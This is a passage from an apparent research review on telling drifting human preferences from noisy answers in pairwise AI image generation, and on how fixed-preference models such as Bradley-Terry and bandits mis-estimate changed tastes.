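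In fact, the flash showed two copies of an unrelated face. After the participant pressed left or right, two faces that she had rated equally appeared, with a frame around the one she had supposedly chosen. Her choice could not have reflected a preference between them, because she made it before seeing either. When participants rated all the faces again, they rated the "chosen" ones higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" ones had not changed significantly.

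The instruction to pick the preferred face mattered. Ratings did not change significantly when another group picked the face they did not prefer, or when people picked the rounder face. So drawing attention to a face with a frame was not enough to make people like it more. In a final experiment, the researchers explained the trick before the second round of ratings. Ratings of the chosen faces still rose, although the difference between chosen and rejected faces was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Nakamura and Kawabata could not tell whether the explanation had weakened the effect, because no comparison group went without it.

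In these experiments people gave their second ratings soon after choosing, and it is unclear how much longer the effect lasts. Nakamura and Kawabata cite a study of holiday destinations in which changes in liking lasted two and a half to three years. Izuma and Murayama question the evidence for such long-lasting change. In the later study they examined, people in the control condition made their choices three years after the first session, when the amount of noise in their answers may have been different. The study also reported that ratings made after three years did not differ significantly from this control.

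In an avatar session, such an effect would normally be gradual and would reinforce choices the designer has already made. Suppose two faces start with equal scores and choosing one adds 0.2 to its score. The designer then has a 55% chance of choosing that face next time, and a 73% chance after five such gains. In this illustration, an arbitrary early choice could grow into a real preference. Under a method that assumes a fixed preference, the designer's taste would appear to have been clear from the start, with less certain early answers.

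The effect could also help start a new direction when an interface forces a choice, as the avatar system did. A designer who dislikes both faces might grow slightly fonder of the one she has to pick. But the gains in these experiments were small, so they do not easily explain the participant who felt that a single unexpected face had changed what they wanted.

Judgements can change more, and more abruptly, when people are misled about what they chose. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph so that the person could explain the choice, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. Most people did not notice, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The researchers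 called this choice blindness.

People may miss the swap because they paid little attention or forgot the first face, so missing it does not prove that their preference changed. In a later experiment, Johansson and colleagues gave people the same pairs again. After a swap, people more often chose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it as more attractive when they saw it alone. This avoids Chen and Risen's objection, because people had originally chosen the other face. If the ratings had only come to reflect a stable preference more closely, they would have shifted towards the face people first chose.

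An ordinary image generator does not secretly swap a user's choices, but someone who clicks the wrong face without noticing might be influenced in a similar way if the system then builds on that face. Memory probably matters here, since Belchev and colleagues found that students who later misidentified the painting they had first chosen were generally more likely to have reversed their choice. They suggest that people who remember a choice may feel some pressure to repeat it.

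### Preferences people form during a comparison

The explanations so far have assumed that a person already has some liking for an image, which then changes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no such preference until someone asks for it. On this view, people form a constructed preference from whatever stands out when they are asked, so asking in a different way can produce a different answer.

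Much of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $90, so both are worth $9 on average. In experiments with such gambles, many people choose the one they are more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Slovic's explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the amount of money. If people were recalling a fixed value for each gamble, both methods should put the same one first.

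Something similar could happen with images. If two faces differ mainly in their glasses, comparing them may lead the designer to form an opinion about glasses. The next two faces may differ in age, and she may hardly think about glasses. If a much later pair differs in both, her answer could depend on which difference she notices first. She might then choose a kind of face she had rejected earlier, even though she never had a settled preference about glasses to change.

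*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose between generated images. Thirty people each completed 60 comparisons while a camera-based eye tracker recorded where they looked. In each comparison, they saw a text prompt with two realistic AI-generated images and chose one at their own pace, taking 11 seconds on average. They then rated their confidence in the choice as low, medium or high.

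At first, people divided their attention about equally between the two images. About one second before they responded, their gaze began to move towards the image they would choose. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. Earlier experiments with other kinds of pictures had found the same pattern, which researchers call the gaze cascade.

The image people looked at first did not predict their choice. But over the whole trial, not just at the end, they spent slightly longer looking at the image they chose than at the other one (2.30 seconds against 2.13) and returned to it more often. A statistical model could predict the choice from gaze with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even without information about where the person looked last.

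People switched between the images more often when they were unsure, 0.38 times a second in low-confidence trials and 0.31 in high-confidence ones. The final movement of gaze towards the chosen image did not differ significantly with confidence. A reward model that received only the click would treat confident and unsure choices as the same evidence.

Papadopoulos and colleagues interpret the shift in gaze as a sign of preference formation. This is plausible for new images, because a person cannot recall an opinion about a picture she has never seen. But she would have to look at both pictures even if her tastes were fixed. Someone who has always preferred warm light still needs to find out which image has the warmer light. Her gaze might settle on that image because she recognises that it fits her existing preference, or because she has already decided and is about to press the key.

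The study therefore does not show that a settled preference changed. The researchers did not measure what people preferred before the comparison or ask them to judge the same pair again later. A change in where someone looks within 11 seconds is also different from a change in what they would choose.

Looking at an image may help create a preference as well as reveal one. Belchev and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose between two pictures and then saw the rejected one for longer. This could lead them to reverse their choice when they saw the pair again. An image generator that keeps showing variations on a rejected face might have a similar effect, but the gaze study did not manipulate what people looked at.

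The gaze study also doesn't show how long a constructed preference lasts. Slovic's account suggests that this depends on whether the same features remain salient. A very different image could draw the designer's attention to a feature she had ignored, such as the lawyer's apparent age, and her next few choices could then look like a sudden shift. If later comparisons drew her attention elsewhere, she might go back to choosing as she did before. This could have happened to the avatar participant who became more interested in women and then went back to men, although the comment is too short to establish it.

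### Options people had not imagined

A generator can also show people something they did not know was possible. This is central to interactive evolution, a method in which a program produces a set of images, a person selects the ones she likes, and the program makes new variations on them. In Picbreeder, a website based on this method, users choose from 15 images at a time. They can publish the images they make, and other users can develop them further.

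*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes how Picbreeder's users, without a shared goal, evolved an abstract image into a recognisable skull in 74 generations. When the researchers gave the same algorithm the skull as its target, it failed in all 20 attempts, each 30,000 generations long. The intermediate images often did not look like a skull, so a program that rewarded resemblance to the target would discard them. The users kept images they found interesting, and some of these happened to lead to the skull.

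Woolley and Stanley think a person's selection criteria probably change during such a search, but they did not measure this. A Picbreeder user could have had the same broad taste for interesting or meaningful shapes throughout and applied it to whatever appeared. Different users also worked on the same image, so a change of direction could reflect a change of user. The paper's experiment gives no further evidence about taste, because its six users had the fixed goal of evolving a simulated robot that could find its way through a maze.

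*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write prompts by asking them questions with pictures as answers. Someone who types "an app icon for hiking" might first choose the main subject from images of a mountain, a boot and a backpack. The system then asks about another feature, such as style or lighting, and adds each answer to a list of requirements that the user can edit. It chooses questions whose answers are hard to predict and likely to make a large difference to the image.

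The study had 128 participants, half of whom used this system while the other half wrote prompts themselves. Several who used it said its questions raised things they had not considered. One, who had not thought about lighting before seeing the options, wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." In another session, a participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom. After six rounds of generated images, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals and bold pop art, neither of which was in the original description.

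Wen and colleagues call these reports anecdotal. They also note that their method assumes people already have preferences for the system to uncover, whereas real preferences often form during the process. Users modified a requirement in 58 of the 1,199 recorded actions. Some of these users may have changed their minds, but others may have been correcting the system or making an earlier answer more precise, and the study does not separate these cases.

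The comment about lighting has at least two possible explanations. The participant may always have preferred soft evening light but recognised this only on seeing it, or may have had no view about lighting and formed one in response to the examples. "Made me realize" suggests the first, but people may not know which has happened to them.

The same distinction matters when someone finds an image better than anything she had imagined. If the avatar designer switches from older men to a young woman as soon as one appears, her utilities may not have changed, because fixed utilities also cover faces she has not yet seen. In that case she has learned that a better option exists, and her earlier choices between men still describe her taste correctly.

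If she has come to value something new, some of the utilities must have changed. Perhaps the young woman's face makes her think that a lawyer should look approachable, and she now prefers a smiling man to the stern one she chose earlier. This is a sudden shift in her preferences, since both men's faces were already familiar to her.

There is also a case between these two. The designer may have wanted a trustworthy-looking lawyer from the beginning and assumed that this meant an older man. The new face could show her that a younger woman looks just as trustworthy. Her preferences between images would then change because she has learned more about which images serve her aim. A model that scores each image would need to change its scores, even though her aim is the same.

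Of these processes, discovery best fits the avatar participant's report of sudden inspiration, because it can happen with a single image and that image has to be unlike the earlier ones. Its effects could also last for the rest of a session, since the designer still knows about the option when the next face appears, but neither Woolley and Stanley nor Wen and colleagues measured how long such effects last. Gradual change could also follow a sudden discovery. Once the designer has found that she likes the young woman, she may keep choosing similar faces, and each choice could make her like them slightly more.

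## Telling a changed preference from an inconsistent answer

Researchers can distinguish changed preferences from inconsistent answers by asking many people the same question twice and counting how many switch in each direction. One person's reversed choice is not enough to tell which occurred.

### What a second answer reveals

Suppose 100 people compare the same two faces twice, half an hour apart. Each person prefers one of the faces, but each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, meaning it doesn't match the person's preference at the time. If nobody's preference changes, people reverse their answers only when exactly one of the two is wrong. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and the chance of the opposite order is also 9%, so about 18 of the 100 people will reverse their answers.

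About nine people will move towards each face. Someone who prefers A moves towards B if only her second answer is wrong and towards A if only her first is wrong, and these two mistakes are equally likely. Someone who prefers B is also equally likely to move either way, so the split is even whether 50 or 70 of the 100 people prefer A.

Now suppose that 70 people prefer A at first, and 20 of them come to prefer B before the second question. The other 80 people still reverse 18% of the time, about equally in both directions. The 20 who switch will appear to move from A to B if both their answers are right, which has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance. They will appear to move from B to A only if both answers are wrong, which has a 1% chance.

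| | Reversals towards B | Reversals towards A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people with a stable preference | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 20 people who switch from A to B | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| All 100 people | 23.4 | 7.4 | 30.8 |

The total number of reversals doesn't show whether anyone switched. If nobody had switched but each answer had a 19% chance of being wrong, there would also be about 31 reversals, but they would split about 15 to 15 instead of 23 to 7. With stable preferences and a constant error rate, a split at least as uneven as the second would happen only about once in 200 experiments. The difference between the two directions also gives an estimate of how many people switched. Each switcher adds an average of 0.8 to it (0.81 − 0.01), so a difference of 16 implies 20 switchers.

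This test detects a change in the group but doesn't identify who changed. Of the 23 people whose answers moved towards B, about seven preferred the same face throughout. The test also misses changes that cancel out. If ten people switch to B and ten others switch to A, about 31 people still change their answers, but they split evenly between the two directions.

Tiredness can create a smaller imbalance even when nobody's preference changes. Suppose that 70 of 100 people prefer A throughout and the other 30 prefer B. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% by the second question, about 15 people will switch their answer from A to B and 11 from B to A. The switches are uneven because more people prefer A, so more people can choose B by mistake. Researchers can check for this by asking the question twice at each stage to measure how often people contradict themselves early and late in the session.

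### Moral choices repeated over several days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated pairwise comparisons over several days, using moral choices instead of images. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the transplant.

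The researchers invited people to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated scenario, so it is at least 0.5. Someone who saw a scenario ten times and chose patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The researchers call the remaining 0.2 response instability. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the scenario. If everyone deviated from their usual answer 20% of the time, about 32 of 100 people would reverse their answer in the two-answer test even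 if no one's preference had drifted.

The order of answers does not affect this measure. Someone who chose A five times and then B five times has the same stability, 0.5, as someone who alternated between them. Keswani and colleagues do not report which way people reversed. Repeated questions within a 22-minute session could have provided a baseline for choice noise, since slow drift over days would barely affect two answers given that close together. But the score combines them with repeats across sessions.

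People's answers were less stable when scenarios were harder. In the easiest scenarios, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest the features split four to four. A second measure of difficulty, estimated for each person, was the gap between the two patients' Bradley-Terry scores, and smaller gaps went with less stable answers. Answers were also less stable among people who weighed more features and, to a lesser extent, among those who took longer.

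Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is more than random noise because it is related to how people make decisions. But the finding on difficulty does not show that preferences changed, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts more reversals when two options have similar utilities, even if those utilities stay the same.

Their second measure, model stability, provides better evidence of drift. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a model that predicted her choices from the patients' features. They then took the models from two sessions and checked how often they made the same prediction for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The score corrects for agreement by chance:

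Model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. Two models fitted to 60 answers each will disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences are fixed, but constant noise would not make the disagreement grow with time. The disagreement did grow, although the correlation between model stability and the time between sessions was weak, at −0.12. Some of this growth could come from people learning the task in the first session, because the longest gaps usually involve that session.

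The researchers then divided people at the median of each measure, so "unstable" here means only less stable than about half the participants.

| Answers to repeated scenarios | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied more on their most important feature and less on the second |
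| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features but changed how much each one mattered |

The people with stable answers may have simplified their decisions because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues cannot tell which, although the reason affects whether a system should follow the later choices. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models look most like choice noise, since the same model described their choices throughout.

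The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are the hardest to interpret. They may have changed their priorities or answered more randomly. They also decided faster than the 55. The researchers found a correlation of 0.74 in this group between the session number and the total change in how much each feature mattered. But that total adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise. Erratic answers would also make the fitted models vary, even if preferences stayed the same.

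Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The difference was five points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices. Choice noise alone could explain these differences, since no model can predict a random mistake.

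The growth in errors over time is harder to explain by constant noise. The researchers trained the Bradley-Terry network on one session and tested it on later ones. When they trained it on the first, third or fourth session, its errors for people who were unstable on both measures rose significantly with the number of questions since training. When they trained it on the second, the trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). At least some people seem to have changed their preferences or begun to answer more randomly.

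The method would work with generated images. Researchers could repeat pairs, shuffle their positions and test whether models fitted to choices from different parts of a session differ more in their predictions when those parts are further apart. People should also reverse their choices more often when two images are closely matched, as they did with patients. But the 6% to 20% range does not apply to images, because it depends on which scenarios the researchers repeated. Written patient profiles also list every relevant feature, whereas someone may notice a new feature in a face she has already seen. The kidney study measured change over days and introduced nothing like a surprising image, so it cannot be used to estimate how often preferences shift suddenly within an avatar session.

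### Beauty ratings repeated in the same or a different order

Some inconsistency comes from the images people see just before each judgement. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) separated this effect from other variation in people's ratings. Participants rated the beauty of 75 photographs from 1 to 7, then rated them all twice more, once in the original order and once in a new order.

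If earlier images affect ratings, showing a person the same photographs twice in the same order should repeat much of that effect. The person's two ratings of each photograph should then be closer than if the second showing used a new order, which gives each photograph different neighbours. The extra variation with a new order is the part due to sequence.

Order made no significant difference for varied photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. The standard deviation of the change in a rating was 0.87 points when the order stayed the same and 0.90 when it was new. For sunsets it was 1.31 in both cases. Order mattered only for photographs of one model in the same outfit and slightly different poses, where the standard deviation was 1.13 in the same order and 1.20 in the new one. For these photographs, order accounted for about 11% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation)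 in the new order, and the rest was present even when the order stayed the same.

An avatar session with many similar faces most resembles the photoshoot. If the result applies to generated faces, previous images would explain a small part of people's inconsistency. But Pombo and colleagues studied ratings of photographs, and in a pairwise comparison the image shown beside a face could affect the choice more than the image shown before it.

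The remaining variation is not necessarily random, because a lasting change in taste between the first and second rounds would appear whether the order was the same or new. Average ratings changed slightly in later rounds, falling about 0.2 points for the sunsets and rising about 0.1 points for the photoshoot images. But if all the ratings move by the same amount, people's choices between two images need not change.

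Memory can hide inconsistency, because people may repeat an old rating instead of judging the image again. To measure this, Pombo and colleagues ran another experiment in which each photograph had a person's name, such as Rose or Fred. Participants later rated every image from its name alone, without seeing it. The researchers treated a normal repeat rating as a combination of this memory and a fresh impression, each weighted by its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance:

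1/σ²(fresh impression) = 1/σ²(repeat rating) − 1/σ²(memory)

With 75 images, the standard deviation was 0.91 for repeat ratings and 2.23 for ratings from memory, which gives an estimate of about 1.00 for repeat ratings without memory. Memory had made people look about 10% more consistent than they were. When participants rated each image again immediately, the standard deviation was only 0.24, compared with an estimated 0.52 without memory. A repeated pair therefore needs other images in between, or people may remember their first answer.

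### Whether every inconsistent answer is noise

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that before training reward models on people's answers, developers should check whether those answers reflect preferences at all. They sort inconsistent answers into four types. In a non-attitude, the person has no preference and answers only because someone asked. A constructed preference depends on what stands out at the time. A measurement artefact comes from a problem such as misunderstanding the task. The fourth type is a real preference that the person has not yet settled.

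Researchers have proposed four checks for telling a changed preference from an inconsistent answer: repeating a question later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the options, and seeing whether a person gives similar answers to different questions about the same value. They applied the first two checks to existing ratings of text.

The first check used PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people whose scores for replies to similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. They flagged 136 pairs of ratings, but only 44 pairs were for exactly the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Another 70 pairs had identical or nearly identical prompts but different replies, which a person can reasonably score differently.

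Of the 44 exact repeats, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as an unsettled preference. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

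These labels are the researchers' own judgements. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but the type of content was one of the things they considered when classifying answers. How common inconsistency was is also unclear, because they selected the 44 cases for their differing scores and do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores. For the wider set of similar prompts, the main analysis gives an inconsistency rate of about 20%, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives about 55%.

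The rewording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

Two of these pairs show why the direction of a difference matters. One asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the other asked how to find weaknesses in software. Ratings differed by more than 30 points for 24% of people on the reactor pair and 22% on the software pair. But the average rating differed by 15 points between the reactor requests, because one wording tended to seem more harmful, and by only one point between the software requests, because people's differences largely cancelled out.

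Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistency can be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a model can treat this as a weak preference for A. They object that a standard noise model does not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on the wording. They would give less weight to answers from people who have no preference, and rewrite the question when its wording affects the answers. They also note that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits explained little of it.

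They also argue that inconsistent people differ systematically from everyone else. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Selecting only these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests in small panels. But this analysis measured consistency by how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of her ratings, rather than by repeating questions. Someone who saw large differences between requests on the same theme would therefore count as inconsistent, even if she would give the same answers again.

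The four types do not include preference drift. In the proposed checks, a different answer on a later occasion suggests that the person had no preference, so a developer might give her answers less weight or exclude them. An avatar designer who changed her mind would also fail these checks. To avoid discarding her answers, developers would need to check whether the later ones agreed with one another.

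### What ratings, pairs and rankings record

Some interfaces can reveal a changed preference better than others. Ou and colleagues tested six on text summaries and photographs. In the simplest, people rated one result at a time, and in another they chose between two. The other four showed several results, which people rated separately or ranked. Some rankings allowed ties, and one also let people show how far apart the results were on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent".

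The way a person uses a rating scale can change during a session. If she gives a face 80 early on and 60 later, she may like it less, or she may have become stricter after seeing better faces. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because a general change in strictness affects both images. But it doesn't show how strongly she prefers one face, and if she later reverses her choice, it doesn't show whether she came to like one face more or the other less.

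A ranking records several comparisons at once, so ranking four images gives the order of six pairs. But a ranking without distances doesn't show whether the best image is excellent or merely the least bad, and it can't be linked directly to the next ranking unless they share an image. The interface that combined rankings with a scale records the order and the distances, but its scale can shift in the same way as a rating.

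People went through more rounds when rating one result at a time than when choosing between two. For photographs, ranking with distances led to higher ratings and higher estimated utilities than the other interfaces. Choosing between two was faster per round than ranking with distances, and participants were about equally satisfied with the results.

The experiment did not measure changing objectives. Participants could stop after a few rounds and worked for at most 20, and the researchers did not repeat a pair to see whether the answer had changed. They designed their optimizers on the assumption that each person had one latent preference function for the whole session. Ratings rose over the rounds, which Ou and colleagues treated as a sign that the system was approaching what people wanted. Ratings would also rise if people came to like the kind of picture the system kept showing.

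### An experiment to test for sudden shifts

A search of arXiv preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study of multi-turn image generation that measured preference drift directly, though several record a series of choices for other purposes. In one experiment in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026), users needed an average of 11.2 rounds of feedback to reach a satisfactory image, but they could see a target image throughout, so they had little reason to change their aim. Rajagopalan and colleagues found that their system did worse when users chose from ten images at once, which they attribute to less reliable answers.

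*PrefGen* (2025) describes an image generator that takes a user's past preferences as input. When it was given the same prompt, "a beautiful landscape", with different periods of one user's history, the colours and mood of its images changed to match each period. The generator can therefore follow a changing history, but this result does not show whether the user's taste had changed or whether, for example, she had been choosing pictures for a different purpose.

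A direct test of sudden shifts would need to randomly assign people to see a surprising image or not. Suppose everyone designs a lawyer avatar and first sees a series of older men. Halfway through, the system shows half the participants a young woman and the rest another older man. Researchers could choose two new faces that other people had already rated about equally attractive, so that the groups differ in how unusual the new face is and not in how good it is.

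The test also needs probe pairs, fixed pairs of images that everyone sees several times. These should show only men, such as a stern man beside a friendly one, because including a young woman would reveal the surprise too early. A participant who picks the young woman when she appears may only have discovered a better option, but a new preference for the friendly man over the stern one would be a real change. The researchers should decide in advance which direction would count as a shift towards the new face, and include some unrelated pairs for which preferences should not change.

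Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between repeats. With ten probe pairs, a session could run as follows:

1. Participants answer the ten probe pairs.
2. They make 20 choices while designing the avatar, then answer the probes again.
3. They make another 20 choices and see either the very different face or the similar one.
4. They answer the probes a third time.

This comes to about 71 comparisons, which would take 13 minutes at the 11 seconds per choice in the gaze study of generated images. The system should swap the left and right images at random, let people say that neither is better, and keep the probe answers out of the search so that they do not affect which faces appear next.

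Reversals between the first and second set of probes would show how much people's answers change without the surprise. Choice noise should produce similar numbers of reversals in both directions in each group. Gradual drift should also appear in both groups, before and after the new face. A sudden shift would appear as extra movement towards friendly men right after the new face, mainly among people who saw the young woman.

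The 14 participants in the avatar study would be far too few to tell changed preferences from inconsistent answers. Suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and that 20 in 100 people change their preference after seeing the young woman, while nobody changes in the other group. With one probe pair per person, a study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 5 in 100 change, it would need about 1,900 in each group. Using several probe pairs per person would reduce these numbers, but not in proportion to the number of pairs, because one person's answers are related.

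Participants could also explain their choices at the end, since Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why preferences change. These explanations can only supplement the choices, because in the kidney study the people with the most stable answers tended to name more features as important than their choices seemed to depend on.

A retest several days later, without showing the young woman again, would show whether the effect lasts. If people return to their earlier answers, the surprising face probably affected only how the next few images looked to them. If they still prefer the friendly man, the change has outlasted the session. The researchers would need to recruit extra people because many may drop out. In the kidney study, only 404 of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. The researchers would also need to check that dropouts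 were similar in both groups, since people who disliked the surprise might be less likely to return.

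## What happens when a method assumes preferences are fixed

If a person changes her mind partway through a session, a method that assumes a fixed preference averages her old answers with her new ones. The average can misrepresent both her earlier and later preferences, and the error can grow when the method also uses that average to choose the next images.

### An average that fits neither period

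Suppose the avatar designer makes 30 comparisons, each between a man and a woman. A simple Bradley-Terry model gives one score to all male faces and another to all female faces. She picks the man in 16 of the first 20 comparisons, then changes her mind and picks the man in only 2 of the last 10.

| Comparisons | Times she picked the man | Share | Utility gap (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|---|
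| First 20 | 16 | 80% | 1.386 |
| Last 10 | 2 | 20% | −1.386 |
| All 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.405 |

The pooled model assigns her a mild preference for male faces that she never had. She strongly preferred male faces at first and now prefers female faces just as strongly. The model still predicts that she will pick the male face, and it will be wrong four times out of five. Its average penalty on her new choices is 0.84, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives every face a 50% chance and the 0.50 for one that uses her current preference.

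More data from before the change makes the estimate worse. If she had made 80 comparisons before changing her mind and picked the man in 64 of them, the pooled share would be 66 out of 90, or 73%. The estimated gap would be 1.01, which is 2.40 away from her current gap instead of 1.79. The rough 95% confidence interval would also be narrower, running from 64% to 82% with 90 comparisons instead of from 42% to 78% with 30. Extra data normally brings an estimate closer to the truth, but only if all of it reflects the same preference.

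New answers correct the error slowly. If she keeps picking the man 20% of the time, the pooled share falls to 50% only when she has made as many comparisons after the change as before it. If she made 20 comparisons before the change, she has to make 220 after it for the share to fall to 25%.

Statisticians who rank items or teams from pairwise results face the same problem. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (2022) calls it "unrealistic" to assume that comparisons made at different times come from the same distribution.

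### When the estimate chooses the next images

In this example, the designer gets ten chances to choose between a man and a woman after changing her mind. A search system might give her far fewer, because it will mostly generate men if its estimate favours them. In this simple model, a choice between two men gives no information about the gap between men and women.

Suppose only one pair in five includes a woman. Ten mixed comparisons would take 50 rounds, which was the limit for an avatar session in the Tokyo study. The 20 mixed comparisons needed to bring the estimate down to 50% would take 100 rounds. A system that showed only the highest-scoring faces would never show her a woman, so its estimate would not change.

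Most search systems explore to some extent by showing options they are uncertain about as well as those with high scores. But exploration often declines as answers accumulate, even when new answers contradict the system's predictions. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes this problem in neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network to predict how much a person will like each option. In a common version, the uncertainty about an option depends on how often the system has tried options with similar features, not on whether its predictions were right. With a single feature, the uncertainty after n tries is 1/√(1 + n). It falls from 0.22 after 20 tries to 0.18 after 30, even if the last ten answers all contradict the first 20, so the system becomes less likely to explore when its predictions are wrong.

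Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy measured how much worse a method does when it assumes preferences are fixed, using a simulation based on real ratings of text. They used PRISM, the collection of chatbot replies rated by people, and trained a model to predict each person's ratings. They then reversed the ratings for some people, so that each person's favourite reply became their least favourite. For each prompt, the system chose one of four replies and received only that reply's rating. The table shows the average rating at the end of the simulation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

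| People with reversed ratings | Model never updated | Updated model that picks the top-scoring reply | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the people had reversed ratings, the old model did worse than random choice. Updating it helped considerably, but the updates used only the 2,000 most recent ratings, so this result does not show that a method that weights all past answers equally would do as well.

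They also prove that the loss from never updating keeps growing. It is at least the share of people who changed, times the number of choices since then, times the average loss per choice. If half the users change and each bad choice loses 0.4 points, the system loses at least 200 points over the next 1,000 choices. A pooled model that keeps learning will eventually reverse its prediction, but it repeats the same mistake until then.

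Most real changes in preference are probably less extreme than a complete reversal. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy describe someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but cares about accuracy as much as ever. Someone designing an avatar may switch from wanting a man to wanting a woman, but still want a friendly expression and a plain background. Their earlier feedback on those features remains useful.

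A designer could make such a system explore more, but when the model is right, exploratory images are on average worse than the ones they replace. Exploring too little delays the model's recovery when it is out of date. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy conclude that no fixed amount of exploration is best in both situations.

Even so, some variety can help. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarizes product reviews and learns which aspects of a product a reader cares about. In one simulation, the reader's interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. The system's estimates lagged behind the change, but a version that picked review passages partly at random recovered better than one that did not. The paper suggests that randomness can reduce "early evidence-selection lock-in", in which early feedback determines what the reader sees later. Such lock-in would explain the avatar participant's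 impression that the first selected image had almost determined everything after it, although a person with a fixed preference could have the same experience.

### Errors that many people share

When a reward model pools choices from many people, some errors cancel. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer face A to face B, and each has a 10% chance of choosing the face they don't prefer. On average, 54 will choose A, because mistakes by people who prefer B offset most of the mistakes by people who prefer A. With enough annotators, A will reliably get more votes, though by a slightly smaller margin than if nobody made mistakes.

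Now suppose all 100 people see the same striking picture just before this pair, and it leads ten of the 55 who would have chosen A to choose B instead. If nobody else changes their choice, 45 choose A and 55 choose B. Showing 10,000 more people the pictures in the same order would only make the wrong result look more certain.

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) found a shared error of this kind in ratings of machine translations. At least 15 workers rated each batch of 100 translations, all in the same order. In a single worker's ratings, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' ratings reduced the difference only to 0.12.

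They recommend showing each worker the translations in a different random order. Suppose the previous translation raises or lowers a rating by 0.09. If all 15 workers see the same translation beforehand, their average rating is off by 0.09. If each worker is equally likely to see a good or a bad one beforehand, the errors partly cancel, and the average is typically off by only about 0.02.

Whether the error matters also depends on how developers use the data. Mathur and colleagues expected little effect on comparisons between whole translation systems, because each system's translations appeared in many random positions. But the scores of individual translations were still biased, which they considered a problem for training automatic quality measures. A reward model is such a measure, since it learns from judgements of individual outputs.

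Randomizing the order of items does not remove effects that depend on how long people have been working. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels from 908 people who each labelled 50 tweets. People were 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it offensive. The tweets were in random positions, so their content is unlikely to explain the decline. Beck and colleagues suspect tiredness or boredom.

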